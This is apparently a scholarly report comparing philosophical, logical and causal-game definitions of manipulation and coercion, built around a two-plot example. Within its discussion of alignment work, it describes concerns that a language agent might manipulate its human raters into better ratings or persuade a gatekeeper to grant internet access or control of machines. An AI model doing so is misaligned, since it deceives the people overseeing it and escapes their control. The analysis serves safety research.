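On Noggle's account, S acts manipulatively if S tries to move any of T's levers further from what S takes to be the ideal settings for T. Lying and distracting someone with irrelevant truths are therefore both kinds of manipulation. So is tempting a person who is fasting, which tries to give them a desire that conflicts with their own judgement. In Noggle's example for emotion, Hansel has agreed to take turns with Gretel in choosing a restaurant, but he sulks when her turn comes, hoping that sympathy will make her give his preference more weight than it deserves.

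The advantage of this account is that no technique is manipulative in itself. Vivid descriptions of starving children are not manipulative if the speaker wants the listener to give the children's suffering its proper weight. A psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgement is providing therapy. Klenk similarly notes that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint, so a program could not identify manipulation from the words alone.

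Noggle uses the influencer's own standards to preserve the parallel with lying, since a liar says what the liar believes to be false, and to ensure that people can tell whether they themselves are manipulating. But these standards also imply that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts this and says that we should condemn the racist for racism instead. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, but then an honest S who misread a flood gauge could count as manipulating T, which seems at least as odd.

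The influencer's standard also helps explain why some of Gorin's counterexamples are manipulation. The man who plans to lie is trying to make his victim trust him more than he thinks they should. The candidate wants voters to concentrate on issues that she considers less important than global warming. Both use only sound arguments, but each is trying to move people away from what the influencer regards as ideal. James is harder to fit in. If he agrees with Jacques that God doesn't exist and that life without God is pointless, he does not lead Jacques astray by James's own standards, so Noggle would have to say that James does something terrible but does not manipulate him.

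Gorin also objects that Noggle overlooks manipulators who think their targets will end up doing the right thing. But Noggle's ideals apply to states of mind, not to the resulting behaviour. A doctor who lies to get a patient to take a needed drug is still trying to give the patient a false belief.

Klenk raises a different problem, that some manipulation seems to involve no intention to lead anyone astray. Software can test versions of a web page and automatically adopt the one that produces the most sales, even if it does so by confusing customers. The site's owner may not know how the page works, and the software presumably intends nothing. Klenk's solution is to treat manipulation as indifference to whether an influence reveals reasons.

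### Pressure

Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are also difficult for the trickery account, because the target may see the situation quite accurately. Some philosophers therefore place manipulation between persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts a great deal. Faden, Beauchamp and King gave an early example in their 1986 history of informed consent. A doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient, though not convinced, takes it to stay on good terms. This falls between persuasion and coercion because the doctor makes refusal unpleasant, but not so unpleasant that no one could reasonably be expected to refuse.

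Most supporters of this idea say only that pressure is one form of manipulation, since people can also manipulate by lying, which need not involve pressure. Even that may be too strong, because a library fine puts slight financial pressure on readers to return their books but does not manipulate them. In one of the first philosophical papers on manipulation, published in 1978, Joel Rudinow argued that pressure is manipulative only when it plays on a supposed weakness that will make the target unable to resist.

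Noggle later tried to explain pressure and trickery together. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), he argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, against their own better judgement. Acting this way is a mistake, as is adopting a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) therefore defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes.

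In the two-plot case, S's threat to burn the crops makes plot A worth less to T than plot B, so T makes no mistake by taking plot B. If S instead threatens only to sulk, this lowers plot A's value to T by 0.4, to 2.6. Plot B is worth only 2, so if T gives in, it knowingly chooses the worse option. On Noggle's account, the threat to sulk manipulates T, but the threat to burn the crops does not.

This view separates manipulation from coercion neatly, but it has the awkward consequence that some emotional blackmail, a standard example of manipulation, doesn't count as manipulation. Suppose Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya, and she rightly values the friendship more than what he wants her to give up. She makes no mistake by giving in, so on this view Irving has not manipulated her. Likewise, a parent who calmly decides that an end to the nagging is worth the price of a phone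 has not been manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry leaves open whether Noggle's claim about akrasia will convince people.

A simpler solution is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Some AI researchers add bypassing as a third alternative. Klenk objects that this kind of definition inherits the false positives of each part. It also makes prevention harder, because a remedy for one kind of manipulation may do nothing about another. For instance, a disclaimer can expose a hidden influence but does not stop nagging.

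In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) abandons the search for a strict definition and argues that to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. The comparison fits better the more an influence exploits psychological weaknesses, conceals how it works, or has similar features, but no single feature is essential. This account explains why borderline cases are hard to settle, though it also means that some have no definite answer.

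### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, count online influence as manipulation only if it is covert and exploits weaknesses in how people decide. An influence is covert if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. They require covertness because people who notice an influence can take it into account like any other fact. If people don't notice it, someone else's plan has shaped their decision without their knowledge.

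Klenk argues that hiddenness is a poor test for manipulation. It includes too much, because hidden mental processes contribute to many ordinary decisions that nobody has manipulated. It also misses cases in which people recognise manipulation while it is happening. Home buyers may know why an estate agent has filled a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and customers may know why a company has made it so tiring to cancel a subscription. Klenk also worries that if manipulation stops being manipulation once people notice it, the obvious remedy is to train potential victims to spot it, when regulators should be restraining the manipulators.

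Requiring that the influence exploit a weakness answers part of the first objection, since relying on a generally sound mental shortcut need not exploit a flaw. But some hidden influences still seem innocent. Suppose your friends know that you want to drink less and quietly share articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You read the articles and drink less. Defenders of the account accept that your friends have manipulated you, and say that you would feel manipulated if you found out. Others may think your friends only gave you accurate information at a useful moment.

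Defenders have two replies to the cases of open manipulation. One is that the intention may be hidden even when the influence is not. This fits Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend, but not a teenager nagging for a phone, whose intention is obvious. The other is that open guilt trips and temptations are not manipulation. They argue that if you know what someone is doing and can't resist, that person has coerced you, and if you could have resisted, you have merely acted on bad reasons.

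The quirk is a good test of this reply. Suppose S tells T exactly what it is about to do, then triggers the quirk, and T still takes plot B. This does not look like coercion, because S has not threatened T or made either plot less valuable. T has not acted on a bad reason either, because it has not acted on any reason. Apart from the warning, S has done the same thing as in the silent version, and the warning has not helped T resist. If the silent version was manipulation, it is hard to see why the announced version is not. Hiddenness seems to matter mainly because it usually makes an influence harder to resist.

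It is also unclear whether the thing that has to be hidden is the intended result, the psychological mechanism or the source of the message. Klenk notes that if it were the source, any text written by an AI system would be manipulative unless it was labelled as AI-written.

### The accounts applied to the two plots

The table shows whether each version of the two-plot case is manipulation on each account. Bypassing has its literal meaning here, and the account of trickery is Noggle's from 1996.

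| Version | Bypassing | Trickery | Pressure short of coercion | Hidden influence | Noggle's mistake account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lie | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Offer | No | No | No | No | No |
| Threat | No | No | Only if it is too mild to be coercion | No | No |
| Bypass | Yes | Yes, if the quirk works by giving T a desire | No | Yes, unless T notices | Yes |

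The lie counts as hidden influence because T doesn't know that S is using a falsehood, even though T knows that S is trying to influence it. The weakness S exploits is T's lack of information about plot A.

The mistake account groups the lie with the bypass and separates both from the true report, the offer and the threat. This grouping is probably the closest to ordinary usage, but it depends on a judgement about what would be a mistake for T. That judgement is easy when T's payoffs are given and much harder when the influence changes what T wants. If S cares only about getting T to move, the true report is manipulation on Klenk's account but not on any of these five.

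### Is manipulation wrong by definition?

Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence other than coercion, the way one might define murder as wrongful killing. Allen Wood argues that moral debate goes better when words like "manipulation" refer to facts that can give us reasons to condemn something. If manipulation were wrong by definition, we would have to decide whether an act was wrong before we could call it manipulation, and calling it manipulation would give us no further reason to condemn it.

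Manipulation also seems justified in some cases. Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, now an FBI interrogator, plays on her emotions until she reveals where it is. Almost nobody would say he should have let it explode. One explanation is that manipulation always counts against an action, but other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, Irving should still prefer an honest method if one would work equally well. Another explanation is that manipulation is normally wrong but not in circumstances like these, so he has no reason to prefer the honest method. Marcia Baron combines the two ideas. On a view like hers, misdirection in a game is not wrong at all, but in other cases manipulation is wrong, and only something more important can justify it.

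Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad. He counts many everyday kindnesses as manipulation, such as using non-rational means to calm someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes smoothly. His disagreement with Noggle is partly about words, because Noggle would call much of this "non-rational counselling" and agree that it is harmless.

Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) proposes a legal right against manipulation. He doubts that any definition captures the everyday concept exactly, but argues that the law needs only an approximate definition that identifies the forms worth regulating.

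### What is wrong when the target benefits

Much manipulation is wrong at least partly because it harms people, but sometimes the target gains. Suppose plot A has a defect that makes it worth only 1. S knows this, but T distrusts S and would ignore a warning. S triggers the quirk, and T gets 2 from plot B instead of 1 from plot A. If manipulation were wrong only because of the harm it does, this case would not be wrong.

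Many people would say that S has still interfered with T's autonomy, meaning its ability to run its own life. But manipulation can also support autonomy. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. This seems justified, though another way would have been better. Defenders of the autonomy explanation can say that he briefly reduced her autonomy to increase it overall.

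Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy is the issue. She argues that manipulators usually leave the choice to their targets, and that people would not want to eliminate manipulation from their lives, since courtship would hardly be possible without it. One reply is that false beliefs and pressure make people less able to achieve their own aims, even if they still make their own choices. That reply works for the lie, but not when S triggers the quirk to save T from a bad plot, because T then achieves its aims better than it would have alone.

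A Kantian explanation does better here. Renzo argues that manipulators use people's capacity for choice to serve the manipulator's ends, and that even well-meaning manipulators do this, because they impose on others the end of making them better off. Noggle similarly argued in 1996 that manipulation is an affront to people as rational and moral agents, who aim to have the right beliefs, desires and emotions. In his later work, he holds that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. This seems to miss something, since people often feel violated when they discover that someone has manipulated them, but do not usually feel this way about their own mistakes.

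Gorin thinks benevolent manipulation is sometimes not wrong in any respect. He imagines a doctor who frames a choice for a severely depressed patient so that she decides as she would if she were well. Gorin calls this manipulation but sees nothing wrong with it, because the patient is not responding well to reasons and the doctor is helping her do what she has good reason to do by her own standards. This argument would not excuse S, because T can compare the plots well if it has the right information.

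The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and that these terms vary between relationships. She discusses Tom Sawyer, who pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence so that his friends will do the job for him and pay him to let them. A trick that is acceptable between boys at play might not be between a doctor and a patient.

Sophie Gibert argues that there is no special wrong of manipulation. On her view, wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, such as one that would exist even if no one had the concept of manipulation. To apply this to S's well-meant use of the quirk, she would have to identify the right S infringes and give an independent reason to believe T has it.

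## Formal definitions of manipulation

The philosophical accounts disagree about lies, open guilt trips and the announced quirk, so no formal definition can agree with all of them. A formal definition also needs an exact condition, and hiddenness is a natural choice. Klenk doubts that hiddenness reliably identifies manipulation, but he grants that it is easier to put into practice than the idea of bypassing reason.

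### Concealed influence

Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, define manipulation as deliberately getting another agent to act while making sure that the other agent does not know this. Their "bring it about that" (BIAT) logic gives each agent two standard operators, for knowledge and belief, and two operators for action. $K_T\varphi$ means that T knows $\varphi$, and $B_T\varphi$ means that T believes it. $E_S\varphi$ means that S's actions lead to $\varphi$, whether or not S meant them to, and $E^d_S\varphi$ means that S deliberately brings $\varphi$ about.

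Leturc and Bonnet's logic uses two action operators to distinguish what an agent deliberately brings about from what only results from its actions. For example, a driver crashes a car on purpose to claim the insurance, and the crash kills a person on the road. An earlier logic counts the death as deliberate because it followed from the driver's choice and was not inevitable. In Leturc and Bonnet's logic, the driver deliberately crashes the car, but the death is only a result. Each possible world in the logic has a list of the outcomes that an agent deliberately brings about there, and the list need not include the consequences of those outcomes. An agent always knows what is on its list and what is not.

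In the causal definition of intention, S's intentions follow from its payoffs and its alternatives. Here the modeller has to write them in.

Leaving out any further aims S may have, the basic formula for manipulation is

$$E^d_S\big(E_T\varphi \,\wedge\, \neg K_T E^d_S E_T\varphi\big)$$

In words, S deliberately makes T's actions lead to $\varphi$ and deliberately keeps T from knowing that S did so deliberately.

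Leturc and Bonnet vary the formula in three ways, which gives eight forms, any of which counts as manipulation. Manipulation is strong if S gets T to bring about $\varphi$ deliberately, as when someone secretly steers voters towards a candidate, and soft if T's actions need only lead to $\varphi$. It is constructive if S gets T to do something and destructive if S stops T from doing something. Their destructive example is an attack that cuts a computer off from the rest of its network while the computer does not believe it is under attack. S also makes sure either that T does not know about the influence or that T does not even believe it is happening.

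In their worked example, an online seller asks a customer to trust the quality of a product and adds that the customer is free to check. Leturc and Bonnet note that the words "you are free to" can themselves make people more compliant. The model has four possible worlds, labelled descriptively here:

| World | Customer trusts the seller | Customer buys | Seller deliberately gets the customer to buy |
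|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Innocent sale | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open sale | No | Yes | Yes |
| No sale | No | No | No |

The customer cannot tell the hidden sale from the innocent one, so in the hidden sale the customer does not know that the seller is deliberately bringing about the purchase. The seller's list in that world includes the customer's trust, the purchase and the customer's ignorance, which makes the hidden sale a soft constructive manipulation. In the open sale the customer does know, and this counts as coercion in the logic.

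The model does not represent product quality, so a seller who hides a sales strategy manipulates the customer whether the product is excellent or worthless. The truth of S's statement is likewise irrelevant in the two-plot case. If S says, "I want you on plot B, and plot A has flooded," and T moves, T knows that S deliberately got it to move, so S has not manipulated T even if S invented the flood. (Leturc and Bonnet have a separate formula for lies.) If S makes sure that T does not realise S wants it to move, S manipulates T even if the flood is real.

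The definition also excludes open guilt trips. Suppose Irving makes Tonya feel guilty until she lends him her car, and she sees exactly what he is doing. Leturc and Bonnet can reply that manipulation is by nature invisible to its target, as several of the social scientists they cite maintain. But then coercion is their only category for influence on a target's actions that the target knows about, and a mild guilt trip hardly seems coercive.

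A surprise party gives the opposite result. Tonya's friend invites her to dinner at a restaurant where guests are waiting. Tonya knows that her friend got her to come to the restaurant, so getting her there is not manipulation. But by going she also attends a party, and her friend has made sure she does not know that this was the plan. When her action is described as attending a party, the case is a soft constructive manipulation. One could accept this result alone, since manipulation need not be wrong, but it is harder to accept that the party is manipulation and the guilt trip is not.

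The definition also requires S to conceal its influence deliberately. A recommender that exploits its users' weaknesses without aiming to hide this therefore does not count as manipulating them, even if they don't notice.

The definition refers to a finite set of statements that the agents can reason about. As Leturc and Bonnet acknowledge, one can prove that S manipulates T, but a proof that S does not manipulate T holds only if no agent considers anything outside that set.

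Their logic also leaves out how S gets T to act. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* presents a logic that connects an agent's choices to its beliefs and desires. It defines persuasive influence as deliberately changing someone's choices by changing their beliefs. This definition covers S's reports about the flood, but not the quirk, which doesn't change T's beliefs.

### Benefit and faulty reasoning

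Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, require neither concealment nor intention. On their definition, a language agent's communication with a person is manipulative if the person responds to it in a way that benefits the agent, for at least one of these reasons:

- the communication has bypassed the person's rational deliberation
- the person has adopted a faulty mental state
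- the person is under pressure, because the agent will impose a cost if they refuse.

This definition joins three of the philosophical accounts with "or" and adds a requirement that the manipulator benefit. Philosophers often find it hard to say what counts as a benefit to a human manipulator, but for an AI system, engineers can usually look at the objective they trained it on. Kenton and colleagues include the requirement to pick out manipulation that the objective encourages. If a chatbot trained to prolong conversations says something that upsets a user, and the user leaves, that is an error under this definition, not manipulation.

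They worry most that an agent learning from people's ratings might manipulate the raters into giving better ones, or might talk a human gatekeeper into giving it access to the internet or control over machines. For the first problem, they suggest that someone outside the conversation should judge the agent's behaviour, since a person who has been manipulated may well approve of it.

In the two-plot case, the definition covers the lie, the threat and the bypass, but not the truth or the offer. The three versions it covers are the ones in which T loses 1, so the definition is useful for identifying harmful influence. It also covers the open guilt trip, which Kenton and colleagues list among their examples. But it does not separate manipulation from coercion, because a threat to burn T's crops is pressure in their sense.

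They admit that the definition may be too broad. If the agent benefits from the response, it covers graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, stories that play on the emotions and jokes that depend on a brief false belief. They reply that someone concerned with safety would want to know about all of these cases and can decide afterwards which ones matter. That is reasonable for screening, but the definition does not settle whether a particular case is manipulation in the ordinary sense. It also does not formally define "bypassed" or "faulty", so somebody has to judge whether they apply.

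The definition may also be too narrow. Carroll and colleagues argue that everything training encourages cannot be inferred from the objective alone. A language model can learn to manipulate by imitating text that contains manipulation. If its objective is only to predict the next word of that text, it scores no better when a reader gives in, so it does not meet the requirement of a benefit.

### Four axes instead of one definition

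Carroll and colleagues argue that the possible definitions of manipulation depend on four factors: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether the influence is harmful. They do not choose a definition themselves. In terms of these four factors, Leturc and Bonnet's definition combines intent with covertness, while the definition from *Alignment of Language Agents* mainly combines incentive with harm.

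To identify incentives, they recommend the path test for an instrumental control incentive. The graph is hard to draw because it is unclear where a person's beliefs end and their preferences begin, and an AI system may represent the world in terms that match neither. The period over which the system's score accumulates also matters. A recommender cannot get a user addicted with one post, but it might if it maximises engagement over months. An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, because a system may never act on it, and a system with random settings could, by a very unlikely chance, behave as manipulatively as possible.

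If a definition of manipulation didn't require intent, it would cover a system that covertly harmed someone while trying out actions at random, as long as its objective happened to reward the result. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. To test for this, they suggest using Kenton and colleagues' work on discovering agents. An experimenter would change the system's environment and see whether the system adapted in a way that preserved or increased its influence. For instance, the experimenter could block misleading headlines on a platform and see whether the recommender switched to posts that make people angry. There is no agreement on how much planning is enough to count as intent.

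Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask them, but people may be wrong about how a system works, and the question may prompt them to say that the system influenced them. A less direct measure is how well people understand the system, but it is unclear whether they have to be unaware of how it makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or its existence. Carroll and colleagues still think that manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't, though the announced quirk fits neither description.

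For harm, one can ask whether the person would have been better off without the system's action. It is better to compare how the person changed with how they would have changed without the system than to treat any large change as harmful, which would imply that a news service harms its readers by informing them. The comparison depends on what "without the system" means, because the user might have seen posts in random order, used a competitor's recommender or stayed offline. They might also have drifted to the political left or right, and calling that drift natural is a political choice.

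Carroll and colleagues see some promise in asking people what they want. A social media company could ask users how much time they want to spend on its platform next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. However, the company's interests may conflict with users' answers, and respecting some of those answers may be wrong. If the target is an AI agent, harm must be defined differently. *Inter-Agent Influence* defines coercion with reference to things such an agent would try to protect, including its tools, performance scores and ability to finish its tasks.

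Some researchers avoid these problems by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. Carroll and colleagues object that a program that chooses maths exercises for students has an incentive to change what the students believe and would be useless if it did not act on that incentive. Students can also ask for this kind of influence.

A definition that required all four conditions would count the lie and the silent bypass in the two-plot case as manipulation. S has the incentive and the intention in every version, but T can see the offer and the threat for what they are, and the truth does T no harm. Noggle's mistake account groups these cases the same way. But the definition would exclude the announced quirk and the case where S triggers the quirk to save T from a defective plot.

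Recent evaluations of language models each adopt a working definition of manipulation. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in long conversations, defines it as strategic, covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses deliberation. It cites Carroll and colleagues for this definition, which is one of many combinations of conditions they discuss. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy.

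*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) defines manipulation by features such as how hidden an influence is and whether it exploits a weakness. It treats whether the influence is wrong as a separate question, so the definition does not depend on settling disputes about harm. The answer to that question depends partly on whether the influence benefits the user, and an influence can be good for society while being paternalistic towards the individual. All three definitions are meant for labelling conversations, and none gives a condition that one could calculate from a causal model.

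### Three routes to a decision

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full definition of manipulation in structural causal games. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that intention underlies manipulation, among other concepts, but they define only intention. Most of the parts for a definition exist, and the following candidate, which is original to this report, combines them.

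T's choice depends on three things: what T has observed about the world ($o$), what each option pays T ($u$), and how T turns these into a choice ($r$). Assume that T knows of any payment or penalty that S has committed itself to, and count these under $u$. If S does nothing, T chooses $r_0(o_0,u_0)$. If S makes its move, T chooses $r_1(o_1,u_1)$. S's move can then reach T's decision by three routes:

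- The observation route: T's choice would change if S's move altered only what T observes, so $r_0(o_1,u_0)\neq r_0(o_0,u_0)$.
- The payoff route: T's choice would change if S's move altered only what the options pay, so $r_0(o_0,u_1)\neq r_0(o_0,u_0)$.
- The rule route: with T's observations and payoffs held as they are after S's move, T would choose differently if it still reasoned as before, so $r_1(o_1,u_1)\neq r_0(o_1,u_1)$.

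Two of the patterns that Pfeffer and Gal identify, signalling and revealing, correspond to the observation route. The pattern they call manipulation corresponds to the payoff route. None of their patterns corresponds to the rule route, the one that represents bypassing.

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) prove in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* that every intervention in a causal game breaks down into four basic kinds, which are fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. If the mechanism is an agent's decision rule, fixing it replaces the way the agent chooses that rule, and can cut the arrows that make the rule depend on payoffs. The quirk intervenes on T in this way. Unlike Hammond and colleagues, Mishra and colleagues also allow interventions that only some agents can see, so their framework can represent both a quirk that only S knows about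 and one that S has announced.

In their framework, however, the modeller makes the intervention, whereas here S has to make it. An ordinary mechanised graph has no arrow from one agent's decision to another agent's decision rule, so the candidate definition has to add one.

Under the candidate definition, S manipulates T if S's move changes T's choice by changing how T chooses, and S intends that change. The second condition uses the causal definition of intention, under which S intends to trigger the quirk. If S had only wanted to burn stubble, and the smoke had made T too drowsy to compare the plots, S would not have manipulated T.

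In the two-plot case, only the bypass meets the definition. The offer and the threat use the payoff route. The true report and the lie use the observation route, because T still compares the plots in the same way, using what S has told it. A threat that S cannot carry out also uses the observation route, because it changes what T believes but not what T would get. The announced quirk counts as manipulation, as the silent one does, because knowing about the quirk does not stop it from working.

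Noggle and Carroll et al. treat deception as a kind of manipulation, so excluding lies departs from their usage. Someone who prefers the broader usage could say that S manipulates T if S either deceives T or changes T's choice by the rule route.

A harder problem is that a modeller can often assign the same influence to more than one route. Tonya's guilt could be an unpleasant result of refusing Irving, which would make it part of her payoffs, or it could distort how she weighs her reasons. Even the quirk works only when T perceives a trigger, so a modeller could say that T has always had the rule "take plot B when triggered" and has merely observed the trigger. The problem is acute for language models. Their internal settings usually stay fixed during a conversation, so everything another agent sends them is, in one sense, an observation.

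The definition of an agent in *Discovering Agents* suggests a test for whether something S sends to T is an observation or a change of rule. It is an observation if T would adapt its response to it when the payoffs changed. Otherwise, it is a change of rule. By this test, a report of a flood is an observation and the quirk is a change of rule.

The candidate definition wrongly counts some teaching as manipulation. Suppose plot A yields three sacks of grain worth 1 each, and plot B yields four sacks worth 0.9 each. T knows all this but can't multiply, so it compares the value per sack and takes plot A. S, who still gains 2 if T takes plot B, teaches T arithmetic. T works out that plot B is worth 3.6 and plot A only 3, and switches to plot B. S has intentionally changed how T chooses, without telling T anything about the plots or changing their payoffs, so under the candidate definition S has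 manipulated T.

The table compares the candidate with the earlier definitions. "All four axes" means a definition that requires all the conditions Carroll and colleagues discuss.

| Case | Concealed influence | Benefit and faulty reasoning | All four axes | Intended change of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Only if S hides its aim | No | No | No |
| Lie | Only if S hides its aim | Yes | Yes | No |
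| Offer | No | No | No | No |
| Threat | No | Yes | No | No |
| Silent bypass | If S makes sure T does not notice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Announced bypass | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open guilt trip | No | Yes | No | Depends on the model |
| Surprise party | Yes | If S benefits | No | No |
| Arithmetic lesson | Only if S hides its aim | No | No | Yes |

### A standard of good reasoning

The candidate definition cannot distinguish the lesson, which makes T better at choosing, from the quirk, which makes T worse at it, because it includes no standard of good reasoning for T.

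The adaptation test does not provide one, even though T's choices respond to payoffs after the lesson and not after the quirk. Suppose S gives T a craving that makes it overvalue plot B by 1.5. Plot B is really worth 2 but now seems to be worth 3.5, so T takes it over plot A, which is worth 3. If plot B's real value fell to 0, T would go back to plot A, so T still adapts even though it reasons badly. A change can also make someone less responsive to payoffs without making them reason worse. If a friend convinces Tonya that she should keep her promises even when doing so leaves her worse off, her choices will depend less on her payoffs.

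One could instead judge a way of choosing by the payoff it gives T. The lesson raises T's payoff from 3 to 3.6, and the quirk lowers it from 3 to 2. But if plot A has a hidden defect, the quirk gives T a higher payoff than T's own judgement would. To avoid approving of the quirk in that case, one would have to average over the situations T might face, and somebody has to choose which situations to include. The method also fails when S changes what T wants, because a user who has developed a taste for angry posts may be better off by the new taste and worse off by the old one.

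Research on learning algorithms defines manipulation more exactly. Suppose T plays the same game against S many times. Economists and computer scientists call T manipulable if S can keep earning more than its Stackelberg value, which is the most S could get per round by committing to a strategy and letting T respond as well as possible. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) shows that several popular algorithms are manipulable in some games where the learner has three actions. These algorithms have no regret, meaning that in the long run T does about as well as it would have done with the best single action.

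A stricter condition is that T's algorithm has no swap regret, meaning that in the long run T could not have gained noticeably by replacing every use of one action with another. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) proves that learners that meet this condition are not manipulable in finite games where the players know the payoffs, although S's advantage may take a long time to disappear.

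This standard gives plausible results for the two plots. Suppose plot A is always dry and S can only trigger the quirk or leave it alone. A T that responded as well as possible would always take plot A, so S's Stackelberg value is 0. With the quirk, S gets 2 every year and T would gain 1 each time by taking plot A instead, so T is manipulable. If S can threaten to burn the crops, the threat is a commitment, and the Stackelberg value already includes the 2 that S gets from it. Giving in to the threat therefore does not make T manipulable, so the standard keeps threats separate from manipulation.

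Lies about the flood are harder to handle, because only S knows whether plot A has flooded, and in games with private information, having no swap regret is not enough to protect the learner. The standard also describes T's choices over many rounds, so it can't settle whether S manipulated T on one occasion.

T may need protection even if its way of choosing never changes. Suppose T is the cautious player in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, who judges each move by its worst possible result. If S discloses nothing, T moves right, where the worst result is 1, and gets 3. If S truthfully commits to a choice that raises the worst result on the left from 0 to 2, T moves left and gets only 2.

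The same method works in longer games. If each player moves ten times and always has two options, there are about a million outcomes. S needs at most ten truthful disclosures to lead T to any outcome that this method can reach.

S has used only the observation route and has not lied, so neither the candidate definition nor a definition of deception covers this case. A standard of good reasoning could cover it by comparing T's choice with what a good reasoner would choose given the same observations and payoffs, rather than with what T would have chosen by its old rule. The quirk would still fail this comparison, and the arithmetic lesson would pass. The result for the cautious player would depend on the standard. A reasoner who expected S to follow its own interests would move right and get 3. But the paper assumes that the cautious player does not reliably know whether S is rational, so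 it may be reasonable for that player to prefer a guaranteed 2 to a guaranteed 1.

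## Coercion: threats, offers and the baseline

We could not detect S's threat to burn T's crops by checking whether T reasons well, because T does reason well when it gives in. T compares 1 with 2 under the threat, just as it compares 3 with 3.5 under the offer. In both cases S changes what the plots are worth and leaves T to choose, yet most people would say that only the threat coerces T.

Some philosophers look for the difference in T's state of mind. Harry Frankfurt argued that a coercive threat makes the victim want to avoid the penalty so strongly that this desire moves them whether or not giving in seems reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, few others require this, and many people respond to serious threats calmly and rationally. Hobbes held that agreements made out of fear are valid.

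But if T's reasoning is intact, it is not obvious how S controls T. The philosopher Gideon Yaffe argues that coercers do this by adjusting their threats until the victim complies. If the value of plot B fell from 2 to 0, T would go back to plot A despite the original threat. But if S raised the penalty from 2 to 4, plot A would be worth −1 and T would stay on plot B. S loses nothing by raising the penalty as long as T gives in, so it still gains 2. To get the same result by paying T, S would have to offer more than 3, which exceeds that gain. S can therefore keep T on plot B as T's payoffs change, even though T responds correctly to them at every step.

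### Nozick's conditions

Modern work on coercion mostly starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his account, S coerces T not to do something if and only if:

1. S aims to keep T from choosing to do it.
2. S communicates a claim to T.
3. The claim indicates that if T does it, S will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable to T than not doing it.
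4. T finds the claim credible.
5. T does not do it.
6. Part of T's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

Nozick includes the last condition because people can do what a threat demands for some other reason. *Coercion* (2026), a set of teaching notes on Nozick's essay, gives the example of someone who complies with a threat only to avoid upsetting the person who made it. Nozick also requires that T expect to be worse off defying the threat than complying with it. A listener who says, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off," gives the speaker a reason to stop talking. But talking to someone who can't hear is no worse for the speaker than keeping quiet, so the listener has not coerced the speaker.

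On Nozick's account, S does not coerce T by dragging it off plot A, because T makes no choice. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* treats such force as a second type of coercion, physical instead of volitional. Nozick also excludes threats that fail, and most theorists agree, although some think that a person who makes a serious threat has engaged in coercion even if the target defies it.

The offer also meets the six conditions, and this is the harder problem. S's proposal to pay 1.5 if T takes plot B is also a proposal to withhold 1.5 if T takes plot A, which makes plot A less attractive than plot B. Any offer can be restated this way. "Your money or your life" could describe a robber's threat or a company's offer to sell a life-saving drug.

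Nozick solves this by comparing the proposal with a baseline. A proposal is a threat if the part T likes less would leave T worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it would not. In the threat, that part is "if T takes plot A, S will burn the crops", which leaves T with 1 instead of the 3 that plot A normally yields. In the offer, it is "if T takes plot A, S will pay nothing", which leaves T with the usual 3.

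A mixed proposal shows why we have to compare the outcome of refusing with the baseline. Suppose S will pay T 1.5 for taking plot B and will burn the crops if T takes plot A. T takes plot B and gets 3.5, which is better than the baseline. S has still made a threat, because refusing would leave T with 1, which is below the baseline.

### Which baseline?

Nozick describes the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". These words can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen, and the two differ in his best-known example. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, since refusing would leave the slave no worse off than on any other day, but it is a threat compared with what ought to happen,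 because nobody should be beating the slave at all.

When the expected and moral baselines differ, Nozick uses the one that the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, which has no beatings, so the owner has made a threat. In other cases, the recipient prefers the expected baseline. Suppose a drug dealer says he will stop supplying a regular customer unless the customer beats somebody up. The customer may have no right to the drugs but expects and wants them, so Nozick counts this as a threat too. The teaching notes in *Coercion* object that the dealer has only changed his terms, like a shop that raises the price of bread.

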